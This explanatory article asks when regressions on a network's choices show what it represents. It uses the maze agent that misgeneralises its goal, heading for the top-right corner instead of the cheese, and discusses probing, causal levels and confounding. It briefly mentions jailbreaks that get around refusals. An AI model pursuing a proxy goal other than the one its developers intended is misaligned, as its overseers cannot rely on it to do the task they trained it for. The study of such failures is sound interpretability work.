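# When can a regression on a neural network's behaviour show what the network represents?

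## A maze-solving agent and a regression on its choices

A behavioural regression is a statistical model that predicts a neural network's decisions from features of its inputs, without using information from inside the network. A feature is any measurable property of the input, such as the length of a word or the distance from an agent to its goal. The researcher records a few thousand decisions, measures the same few features for each input, and fits a formula that predicts the decision from them. Accurate predictions do not by themselves show that the network "represents" or "cares about" those features, because a feature can predict a decision merely by accompanying whatever produces it.

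Researchers now use regressions of this kind on language models. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models to compare pairs of entities on a numerical attribute. Surface cues, such as which entity was more popular, predicted the smallest models' choices better than the numbers those models gave. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fitted a regression to choices between two options that differed on four attributes, and treated the result as a working reconstruction of the decision, "not as direct access to ground truth".

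The question is easier to examine in a small network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that sometimes goes to a piece of cheese in a maze and sometimes passes it by. A regression on three distances correctly predicts which it will do about four times in five, which raises the question of whether the agent represents those distances. The agent is a good test case because the team published three kinds of evidence about it: regression statistics, hand-made edits to mazes, and experiments on the network's internals. However, the work is several years old, and the network is tiny compared with a current language model.

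### The agent

The agent is a 3.5-million-parameter policy network, a neural network that takes an observation and gives a probability for each possible action. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's parameters so that actions leading to reward become more probable.

The mazes come from Procgen, a set of sixteen randomly generated games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The player is a mouse that can move up, down, left or right, and the only reward is a piece of cheese. Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and the mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner. At every step the network receives a 64×64 colour image of the whole maze. It has no memory of earlier images, so each action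 depends only on the current image and a random draw from the action probabilities.

In the original game, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues restricted its position during training, following a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. They trained fifteen networks, and for the *n*th network they placed the cheese at random within the top-right *n*×*n* squares. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the fifth network, which was trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5×5 squares. Training ran for 200 million steps over 100,000 mazes, and by the end the agent reached the cheese in nearly every episode.

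Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. This would distinguish an agent that had learned to go to the cheese from one that had learned to go to the top-right corner and would ignore the cheese. The two policies had earned almost the same reward during training, so the reward barely favoured either one. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but uses it to pursue something other than the intended goal. The agent trained with cheese only in the corner square was a clear case, because it went to the corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. When the training region for the cheese was larger, agents reached randomly placed cheese more often, but they still used location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

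The 5×5 network falls in between. In some mazes it goes to the cheese, in others it heads for the top-right corner, and in a few it ends up at neither. This inconsistency makes a regression worthwhile, because an agent that did the same thing in every maze would leave no variation to explain. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later rebuilt the set-up with a simpler maze generator, under the name "Cheese in the Corner".

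### The decision square

Many mazes reveal nothing about which goal the agent is pursuing. If the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, an agent heading for the corner picks it up in passing. To find the informative mazes, Mini and colleagues relied on a property of the generator: its mazes contain no loops. Exactly one shortest path therefore connects any two squares. The path from the start to the cheese and the path from the start to the corner begin together, and in many mazes they part at some square. That is the decision square. TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, defines it as the tile on the route from the bottom-left to the top-right at which the agent has to pick one destination or the other. (TurnTrout is the online name of Alexander Turner, who supervised the project.)

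Both goals require the same moves until the agent reaches the decision square, where they require different ones, so the agent's next move is evidence for one goal and against the other. In training, the two routes almost never split far from the corner, because the decision square, if there was one, nearly always lay inside the 5×5 region with the cheese. A test maze can place the decision square, the cheese and the corner far apart, and the training reward did not determine what the agent should do in that case.

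### Logistic regression

The outcome to predict has two values: the agent reaches the cheese or it does not. Logistic regression is the standard tool for such outcomes. It starts from a probability *p* and converts it to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 71.4% gives odds of about 2.5, or five to two in favour. The natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, can take any value from minus to plus infinity, which makes it a convenient thing to build from a sum:

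$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here the *x*'s are the features of one maze, the *b*'s are the coefficients, and *b*₀ is a constant. Raising feature *x*₁ by one unit, with the other features unchanged, adds *b*₁ to the log-odds. A negative coefficient on a distance thus means that the agent's predicted chance of reaching the cheese falls as that distance grows.

Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), a study of language models answering questions about personal finance, reports a coefficient of −1.334 for questions that required a comparison. Since *e* to the power −1.334 is about 0.26, the odds of a correct answer fell by roughly 74%. The probability falls by a different percentage, which depends on its starting value. A 95% chance of a correct answer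 would drop to about 83%, and a 71% chance to about 40%.

Fitting means searching for the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Mini and colleagues added an L1 penalty, which charges the fit for the total absolute size of its coefficients. The computer minimises

$$-\sum_i \ln(\text{probability the model gave to outcome } i) \;+\; \lambda\sum_j |b_j|$$

where λ sets how heavily size counts. The penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero and sets some of them to exactly zero, when a feature improves the fit by less than it costs to include.

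A regression can fit the data used to produce it and still fail on new data, so researchers usually hold back some data for testing. Mini and colleagues fitted each regression on a random 80% of the mazes and tested it on the remaining 20%, then repeated this with new random splits and averaged the scores. The score is held-out accuracy, the share of held-out mazes for which the regression correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese. Any probability above one half counted as a prediction that it would.

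The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes in the study, so a rule that ignores the maze and always predicts "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate. A regression's accuracy is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

### The study

Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 random mazes and recorded one run of the agent in each. They discarded the mazes with no decision square. They also discarded those with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, partly because these resemble the training mazes and so do not test generalisation. That left 5,239 mazes.

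The outcome variable records whether the agent reached the cheese in a single run, not which way it turned at the decision square. "Did not reach the cheese" therefore covers both going to the corner and ending up somewhere else. The agent also draws each action at random from its probabilities, so a longer path gives it more chances to stray. An agent that took the right step 98% of the time, and never recovered from a wrong one, would complete a 5-step path in 90% of runs and a 30-step path in 55%, even if it had no sensitivity to distance. The real agent can turn back, so the effect must be weaker, but it still makes success less likely on longer paths, as a real sensitivity to path length would. TurnTrout listed this possibility among the questions he put to readers before the team released its results. For this reason, when the team later edited mazes by hand, they looked at the first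 move from the decision square.

The candidate features came from watching videos of the agent. It seemed to go for the cheese more often when the cheese was close to the agent, and when things were close to the top-right corner. Closeness in a maze can mean path distance, which is the number of legal steps between two squares, or straight-line distance, which ignores the walls. Cheese just behind a wall can be two squares away in a straight line but thirty steps away by path. Because the training algorithm discounted later rewards slightly, an agent that was optimal for its training reward would generally respond to path distance alone. Any influence of straight-line distance would suggest that the agent was doing something other than optimising that reward.

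The team used four landmarks: the cheese, the decision square, the top-right square and the 5×5 region. They measured both kinds of distance between five pairs of these, which gave ten features. The eleventh feature was the norm of the cheese's coordinates, which is its straight-line distance from the bottom-left corner of the full 25×25 grid. This was a crude substitute for closeness to the top right that does not require locating the corner of the particular maze.

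Peli Grietzer, who did the statistical work, first fitted a separate regression for each feature, averaged the results over 1,000 random splits, and published them in a 2023 post.

| Feature used alone | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right 5×5 region | 77.5% |
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right square | 77.3% |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | 76.1% |
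| Path distance, decision square to cheese | 75.4% |
| Path distance, cheese to top-right 5×5 region | 73.5% |
| Path distance, cheese to top-right square | 73.2% |
| *Baseline: always guess "reaches the cheese"* | *71.4%* |
| Norm of the cheese coordinates | 71.3% |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to top-right square | 71.2% |
| Path distance, decision square to top-right square | 70.9% |
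| Path distance, decision square to top-right 5×5 region | 70.8% |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to top-right 5×5 region | 70.8% |

Six features beat the baseline, all of them distances to or from the cheese. All six had negative coefficients, meaning the agent reached the cheese less often when the distance was greater, as the team had expected from the videos. The four distances between the decision square and the corner did no better than guessing, although the team's original impression had included the mouse's closeness to the corner.

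The ranking is less certain than it looks from the decimals. With 5,239 mazes, an accuracy near 76% has a sampling error of about 0.6 of a percentage point, and the top two features measure almost the same thing. A feature can also carry information without beating the baseline. For example, if a feature lowered the chance of reaching the cheese from 90% to 60%, the regression would predict "cheese" in both cases, so its accuracy would not change.

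Mini and colleagues used three of the six features in their main analysis, choosing those whose coefficients kept the same sign when they refitted the regression in many ways. These are the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and the path and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese. Because they chose features for stability rather than accuracy, the three do not include the best single predictor in the table. A regression on these three features alone had an average held-out accuracy of 82.4% over ten splits.

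That cuts the baseline's error rate by a little over a third, from 28.6% to 17.6%. No model could eliminate all the remaining errors, because each outcome is a single run of an agent that acts partly at random. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents in 8×8 mazes and tested them with two objects in each maze. For each agent, they gave every object a score and used the difference between two scores to predict the probability that the agent would choose one object over the other. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often for 89.7% of held-out pairs. These outcomes were easier to predict in one respect, because each summarised 100 episodes, which averages away most of the randomness in a single run. The 89.7% accuracy is therefore not directly comparable with the 17.6% error rate.

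Mini and colleagues take the 82.4% accuracy as evidence that the network pursues different goals in different mazes, depending on the layout, and does not choose between them at random. The claim about randomness follows fairly directly, because if the layout carried no information about the outcome, regressions on the layout would have stayed near 71.4% on mazes not used to fit them. But the accuracy is weak evidence about what the agent is pursuing.

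## Prediction, influence, encoding and use

Because three distances predict the maze agent's success with 82.4% accuracy, it is tempting to conclude that they affect its choices, or that the network represents them. These are further claims, and they need further evidence. If the feature is the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, a researcher might mean any of four things:

- *Prediction*: knowing the path distance improves guesses about the decision, in mazes as they ordinarily occur.
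- *Influence*: changing the path distance changes the decision when the other relevant features stay the same.
- *Encoding*: a simple decoder can recover the path distance from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the image.
- *Use*: the network encodes the path distance in activations through which the distance affects the decision.

Use implies encoding by definition. Every other pair can come apart in both directions, as five imaginary agents show.

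The first agent responds only to straight-line distance. Cheese that is far away in a straight line is usually far away by path too, so path distance predicts this agent's choices. But adding a wall that lengthens the path doesn't change its choices. After its first few layers, the second agent keeps only a yes-or-no value for whether the cheese is within five squares of the corner, and it goes to the cheese if the value is yes. Moving the cheese from three squares from the corner to twelve changes the agent's decision, but no decoder could recover the exact distance from that value.

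The third agent's activations record the colour of the floor, which varies at random, but no later computation uses them. The fourth agent goes to the cheese only when a detector for yellow is active. All the cheese in ordinary mazes is yellow, so its colour doesn't help predict the decision there, but making the cheese blue would change the decision. In the fifth agent, a short path makes one group of activations push the mouse towards the cheese and another push it away equally strongly. The two effects cancel, so lengthening the path doesn't change the decision, but silencing one of the groups would.

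| What the imaginary agent does | Feature | Predicts | Influences | Encoded | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to straight-line distance | Path distance | Yes | No | Roughly | No |
| Keeps one yes-or-no value about the corner | Distance from cheese to corner | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Records the floor colour and ignores it | Floor colour | No | No | Yes | No |
| Needs an active yellow detector | Cheese colour | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
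| Has two routes that cancel out | Path distance | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Three levels of evidence

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions of association are about which things go together in the data. Questions of intervention are about what happens when someone sets a variable to a chosen value, which Pearl writes as "do". Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

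The "do" matters for the agent that responds only to straight-line distance. This agent seldom reaches the cheese in ordinary mazes with a 30-step path, so P(cheese | distance = 30) is low. If a researcher adds walls to a maze with a short path until the path is 30 steps long, the agent chooses as it did before, so P(cheese | do(distance = 30)) is higher.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who study the insides of language models often support claims at one level with evidence from a lower one. Their main example is refusal. If the activations at some layer predict whether a chat model will refuse a request, that association justifies saying that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

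Suppose the researchers next overwrite the activations at that layer, let the rest of the network run as usual, and find that the model refuses more often. This shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. Other parts of the network may be able to produce the same effect, so the researchers can't conclude that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. They also don't know whether the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

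The counterfactual question is about a single run. For example, given that a certain jailbreak worked, what change to the activations would have made the network refuse? Extending the answer to other prompts would require a model of how the relevant variables depend on one another.

Answering a counterfactual question takes three steps: infer the circumstances of the actual run, make the change, and compute the outcome with those circumstances unchanged. Joshi and colleagues say that the usual experiments on activations carry out only the second step. All three are easier for the maze agent when the change is to the maze itself, because the only hidden circumstance is the random draw behind each action, which a simulator can save and reuse. Changing "the distance inside the network" is harder, because the researcher must first know which activations to alter.

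Even evidence at the right level can fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up give the same results for both, and only a magnet distinguishes them. In the refusal example, the activations that predict refusal might cause it, or the relationship might be confounded by an earlier layer that detects something else about the prompt and affects both those activations and the response. The maze regression also leaves an equivalence class, because agents that respond to path distance, agents that respond to a correlated distance, and agents that stray more often on long paths could all produce similar results.

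The same paper includes a pilot study of how often published claims go beyond their evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 186 claims from 50 papers, with some human checking. About 53% of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the method could support, or 47% after excluding wording that may be mere convention, such as "the circuit". These percentages are rough. When seven language models graded the same claims, their agreement on the size of the gap between claim and evidence was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The study also counts "encodes" as a claim of the highest level, because the word can suggest that the model computes with the information. If "encodes" means only that a decoder can recover the information, much weaker evidence is enough.

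Influence and use are both claims about interventions, so Pearl's levels do not separate them, but influence concerns changes to the maze while use concerns changes to the activations. A researcher who moves a wall and sees the agent choose differently has evidence of influence, but does not yet know what happens inside the network between the image and the choice.

### What a probe can show

The standard test for encoding is a probe, a small model that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. The researcher runs many inputs through the network, saves the activations at one layer, and labels each input with the property. For a yes-or-no property, the probe can be a logistic regression like the one for the mazes, with activations in place of distances. Its accuracy on new inputs measures how well a weighted sum of activations can recover the property. The probe's output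 never enters the network, so high accuracy doesn't show whether any later layer uses the same information.

The result also depends on how powerful the probe is. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) showed that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. The paper recommends using the best probe available. But a maze image also determines every path distance in the maze, and a powerful enough probe could compute those distances from any layer that preserves the image. The probe must therefore be limited if "encoded" is to describe the network and not just its input. Many studies allow only linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

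In 2020, two teams showed that a network can encode information that it does not need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a matching network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

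Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy dropped to about 63%, but was again almost the same whether or not tense varied. In an artificial task that depended only on the first letters of two strings, the networks even encoded whether an irrelevant, randomly inserted letter was present.

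Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether a model uses information, by deleting it and measuring how much the model's predictions worsened. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed from the activations the direction that the probe relied on, and fitted another probe to what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts the word.

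Removing fine-grained parts of speech cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%, so deleting that many directions, whatever they encode, could account for a little under half of the damage. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, but removing that information slightly raised word prediction accuracy, to 94.2%. Across six properties, a small sample, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, but the phrase-boundary result still clearly shows that a probe can find information that the next step, word prediction, does not need.

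A probe can also miss information that the network encodes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a network trained on records of games of Othello, a board game. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when classifying pieces as black or white, but 99% when classifying them as "mine" or "yours". The network encoded the board clearly, but in terms the researchers had not tried at first.

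By 2026, researchers broadly accepted the gap between encoding and use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, does not count probing alone as an explanation of how a network works. Researchers have recently studied where the gap arises and which probes are least misleading. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether language models can judge the truth of statements containing a negation. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models (models not trained as assistants) did not use it in their answers. Further training as assistants corrected the answers. When Laubrock asked models whether a text came from a human or an AI, their activations again separated the two kinds well, but their answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

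The layers where a probe succeeds can also be a misleading guide to where interventions have an effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied two models that handle both images and text. In one, a probe succeeded at every layer, but interventions had their largest effect at a single early layer. In the other, probes worked well at only some layers, and intervening along the direction under study had no effect.

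A probe can find the wrong direction even when the network uses the information it decodes. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), ordinary linear regressions decoded their target, but changing the activations along the directions they found did not have the expected effect. Regressions with a penalty on large weights, which favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, mostly did have the expected effect when the researchers used the results of interventions to choose the penalty's strength. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into components. Removing components that were important for both a probe and the model changed the model's output far more often than removing the same number that were important only for the probe.

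### What "represents" adds

In machine learning, "representation" often just means an activation. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly. For them, saying that a system represents a property partly explains what the system does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applied three of the philosophers' conditions for representation to language models. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

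*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) illustrates carrying information with two traditional examples: smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. A probe tests for something similar in a network, so the condition of carrying information corresponds roughly to encoding. Harding's second condition corresponds to internal use.

To represent something, an internal state must also be able to misrepresent it. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the mistake by saying the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state stands for the word's part of speech and has the wrong value. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of information, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only when there is one. Information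 in this sense can never be wrong, so something else must determine whether a representation is correct.

For the philosopher Nicholas Shea, the task determines when a representation is in error. On his account, representations are internal states that stand in an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation, and that take part in internal processes serving a task or function. Natural selection or learning can establish the function, and in the maze agent, training would do so. Suppose an activation tracked path distance, and this helped the agent reach the cheese during training. The activation would then be in error if it took its usual value for a short path when the path was long.

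Not everyone thinks the third condition is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure on their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant given the paper's own criteria. The use requirement has wider support. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), for example, takes a representation to be an encoding that the system can exploit.

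### Two networks with the same behaviour

Even perfect evidence that a feature influences a network's behaviour can leave it unclear whether the network represents that feature. For example, two networks that control the mouse at the decision square might both send it to the cheese when the path distance is ten squares or fewer, and to the corner otherwise.

The first network counts the squares along the path, stores the count in one activation, and compares it with ten. The second has one activation for every open square in the maze. It sets the activation for the cheese's square to 1, and then repeatedly gives each other open square 0.8 times the largest value among its open neighbours. Walls block this signal. At a path distance of *d* squares, its strength is

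$$s = 0.8^d$$

The signal is about 0.107 at ten squares and 0.086 at eleven. The second network sends the mouse to the cheese if the signal on the mouse's square is at least 0.1.

The two networks make the same choice in every maze that the game can generate, so a regression on their choices would give the same coefficients for both, and editing one ordinary maze into another would have the same effect on both networks' choices. Path distance influences both networks, but only the first has a variable that counts squares. It is debatable whether the second represents path distance.

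The argument that the network represents the distance to the cheese rests on the signal at the mouse's square. The signal's value, *s*, gives the distance exactly, as ln *s* / ln 0.8. The network uses the signal, because overwriting it can change the decision. The signal can also be wrong. If a smudge in the image weakened it along the way, the mouse might turn away from cheese five squares off, as if the cheese were much farther. All three of Harding's conditions therefore seem to hold. The unusual scale need not matter, since a thermometer also represents temperature by a different quantity, the height of its liquid.

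But a linear probe for distance itself could miss this. For path distances *d* spread evenly from 1 to 30, such a probe on that one activation would explain only about 63% of the variation in distance, while a linear probe for 0.8<sup>*d*</sup> would fit perfectly.

However, the signal could just as well represent discounted reward as distance. With a discount of 20% per step, 0.8<sup>*d*</sup> is also the present value of a reward *d* steps away. In ordinary mazes, distance and discounted reward change together, so we can't tell from the network's behaviour which one the signal represents.

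The two networks can behave differently in an abnormal maze. Suppose the cheese is half as bright as usual and the signal starts at 0.5 instead of 1. At eight squares the signal is now 0.084, and the second network sends the mouse to the corner, while the first still counts eight squares and sends it to the cheese. The signal is wrong by about three squares if it represents distance, but correct if it represents how much reward is on offer and dim cheese is worth half as much. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a general form of this difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Dim cheese nearby and bright cheese farther away can produce the same signal, so a theory of representation has to explain why the signal means "far" and is sometimes wrong, when it could mean "far or dim" and be right.

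The second network's signal is also harder to reuse. To find the length of a trip with legs of three and five squares, the first network could add its two counts. The second would have to multiply its two signals, because adding them gives 0.84, which corresponds to less than one square.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, analyse a formal version of the same puzzle. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One circuit checks each pair and then compares the results. A second circuit gives the same answers but computes them from all four objects in one step, with no separate variable for whether the second pair matches. A researcher can still define such a variable as a combination of the second circuit's parts, and can find changes to the circuit that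 have the same effect as setting that variable.

Geiger and colleagues are willing to say, in a minimal sense, that the second circuit carries out the first circuit's method, but they acknowledge that this sense is very permissive. They discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues which implies that, under mild assumptions, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it if researchers may combine the network's parts in any way they like. Their solution is to ask whether the description helps to predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training. For example, if a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, the same method should also work when the second pair consists of arrows.

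By this test, "represents path distance" describes both maze networks well in ordinary mazes. It describes the second network less well when the cheese is dim or a new task requires adding distances. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares the meanings of "representation" in several fields, advises researchers to state which one they intend. For the second network, it would be more informative to say that its choice depends on a signal that fades with path distance.

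## Correlated features and confounding

Confounding is bias that arises when a feature is correlated with another cause of the outcome that the regression leaves out or models wrongly. In a study of people, the most plausible other cause is often one that nobody recorded. For example, if coffee drinkers have more heart attacks, it may be because more of them smoke, but researchers cannot check this with a survey that did not ask about smoking.

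A feedforward network, which computes its output from the current input in a single pass, is easier to study in one respect because no hidden cause lies outside the input. The maze agent has no memory, so the world can affect its action probabilities only by changing the current image. The random draw behind each action is independent of the maze, so it adds noise without favouring one feature over another.

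Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the numbers that enter an algorithm as causes of its output and distinguish them from the facts they record. For example, a disease causes a symptom, but in a diagnostic algorithm the recorded symptom causes the diagnosis. A researcher therefore doesn't need to know how symptoms and diseases are related to ask what the algorithm would do with a different record.

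Their simplest example is an algorithm with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂. In the data the two inputs are always equal. Anyone who sees that *x*₂ is 1 can predict that the output is 1, but setting *x*₂ to 1 does nothing. To find the effect of setting an input, one averages over the usual distribution of the other:

$$E[Y \mid do(x_2)] = \sum_{x_1} E[Y \mid x_1, x_2]\,P(x_1)$$

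Merely observing *x*₂ would replace *P*(*x*₁) with *P*(*x*₁ | *x*₂), the distribution of *x*₁ in cases with that value of *x*₂. Janzing and colleagues show that the Shapley value, a popular way of dividing credit among inputs, gives the ignored input half the credit if it uses *P*(*x*₁ | *x*₂) and none if it uses *P*(*x*₁).

### Rival explanations inside the image

The maze regression uses path distance, which is one of many functions of the network's actual inputs, the image's 12,288 colour values. The rival explanations are other functions of the same image, such as straight-line distance, the number of turns on the way to the cheese, or the amount of open space around the decision square. There are endless such functions, but a researcher who has saved the mazes can compute any of them years later, whereas a survey researcher who forgot to ask about smoking can't add that variable afterwards.

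This advantage shrinks when a network has memory, because its output then also depends on earlier inputs. A language model in a chat responds to the whole conversation, including any developer instructions hidden from the user, so a researcher who records only the last message can miss a cause of the model's response. For the maze agent, the regression's outcome also depends on a series of images, but the maze and the random draws determine all of them.

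A more serious limit is that researchers can control only for features they think of. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) demonstrated this problem in a simulation. They generated 5,000 images containing combinations of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles, each with a yes-or-no label. Only vertical bars and circles made "yes" more likely, but circles also made rectangles more likely. An image-recognition network trained on the labels labelled 81% of new images correctly. They then analysed the network's answers as if nobody had recorded which images contained circles.

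Rectangles have no effect on the label, but they seem to have one if the analysis leaves out circles. The simulation's formulas imply that among images with no bars, about 60% of those with a rectangle have the label "yes", compared with 55% of those without one.

Sani and colleagues avoided the mistake by using an algorithm that looks for patterns of independence in the data. Horizontal bars also made rectangles more likely. If rectangles influenced the network's answers, horizontal bars should have been associated with those answers too, even among images with the same vertical bars. They were not, so the algorithm attributed the link between rectangles and answers to an unrecorded common cause. This reasoning works only with a feature like the horizontal bars, which affects the suspect feature and has no other connection to the decision. There is no obvious feature of this kind in the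 maze, since moving a wall or the cheese usually changes several distances at once.

### Collinearity

Even when a regression includes all the relevant features, strong correlation among them, called collinearity, makes their separate coefficients imprecise. DataScience+'s *Variance Inflation Factor in R* uses a dataset of 13,115 cars in which engine size and number of cylinders have a correlation of 0.92. To separate their effects on fuel consumption, a regression must rely on the few cars with large engines and few cylinders, or the reverse.

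The variance inflation factor measures the loss of precision. For feature *j* it is

$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

where *R*²ⱼ is the share of the variation in feature *j* that the other features can predict. In a linear regression on *n* cases, the standard error of the coefficient, which is the typical size of its random error, is

$$\text{SE}(b_j) = \frac{\sigma}{s_j\sqrt{n-1}}\times\sqrt{\text{VIF}_j}$$

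where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcome and *s*ⱼ that of the feature. In the maze study, path distance and straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. Its square is 0.785, so the factor for these two features is

$$\frac{1}{1-0.785} \approx 4.65$$

In the regression on three distances, Peli Grietzer computed variance inflation factors of 4.64 and 4.66 for the two distances other than the one from the cheese to the corner. The square root of 4.65 is about 2.16, so correlation among the distances roughly doubles the standard errors of these two coefficients. The 5,239 mazes therefore determine each coefficient about as precisely as 1,130 mazes would if the distances were uncorrelated.

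The corner distances are a far more extreme case. Mini and colleagues first fitted a regression with six distances, including the straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the top-right 5×5 region. These two are almost the same measurement, and each has a variance inflation factor of about 108. Their coefficients' standard errors are therefore about ten times as large as they would be without the correlation, so the 5,239 mazes give only as much precision as about 49 mazes would with uncorrelated distances. The regression on three distances keeps the distance to the square but drops the distance to the region, and the remaining distance has a factor of 1.05.

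These conversions are exact for linear regression but only a guide for the maze study, which used logistic regression with a penalty. In either kind of regression, adding mazes leaves the inflation factor the same but shrinks the standard error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of mazes. Four times as many mazes would halve the standard errors for the two distances to the cheese.

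### Leaving out a feature

More data does not help with confounding. Imagine an agent that prefers cheese that is far away in a straight line but dislikes long paths. Let *x*₁ be the straight-line distance and *x*₂ the path distance, each standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent's inclination to go to the cheese is

$$y = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \varepsilon$$

where ε is noise unrelated to either distance. A researcher who regresses *y* on *x*₁ alone gets, in a large sample, the average of *x*₁*y*. The average of *x*₁² is 1, the average of *x*₁*x*₂ is the correlation *r*, and the average of *x*₁ε is 0. The coefficient is therefore

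$$b_1 = \beta_1 + r\beta_2$$

When straight-line distance is one standard deviation higher, path distance is on average *r* standard deviations higher, and the regression credits straight-line distance with both effects. If the true effects are +0.5 and −1 and the correlation is 0.886, the coefficient is

$$0.5 - 0.886 = -0.386$$

Greater straight-line distance makes the agent more likely to go to the cheese, but the regression gives distance a negative coefficient. With these effect sizes, the coefficient has the wrong sign whenever the correlation exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, it would be +0.2, which has the right sign but is less than half the true size.

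The next table gives the expected coefficient on straight-line distance, plus or minus one standard error, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The true effect is +0.5.

| Number of mazes | Both distances in the regression | Path distance left out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.50 ± 0.22 | −0.39 ± 0.11 |
| 5,239 | +0.50 ± 0.03 | −0.39 ± 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | +0.50 ± 0.002 | −0.39 ± 0.001 |

The regression that leaves out path distance has the smaller standard error in every row, and its inflation factor is 1, the lowest possible value. It looks better by both measures, but its coefficient has the wrong sign as an estimate of influence. The coefficient is still correct for prediction, because this agent does go to distant cheese less often.

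Researchers often treat an inflation factor below some threshold as a sign that correlation is not a concern; Grietzer's post uses a threshold of 4. Kalnins and Praitis Hill (2023), in *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?*, argue that no such threshold has a valid basis. They show that omitting variables lowers the factors, and that a regression missing a relevant, correlated variable can have low factors but misleading coefficients. In *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors*, Kalnins and Praitis Hill (2024) add that very high factors can be harmless, but only if the regression is perfectly specified. The factor of 1.05 for the cheese's distance to the corner therefore shows that the other two distances in the regression barely inflate the standard error of its coefficient, but does not rule out an influence from the discarded distances.

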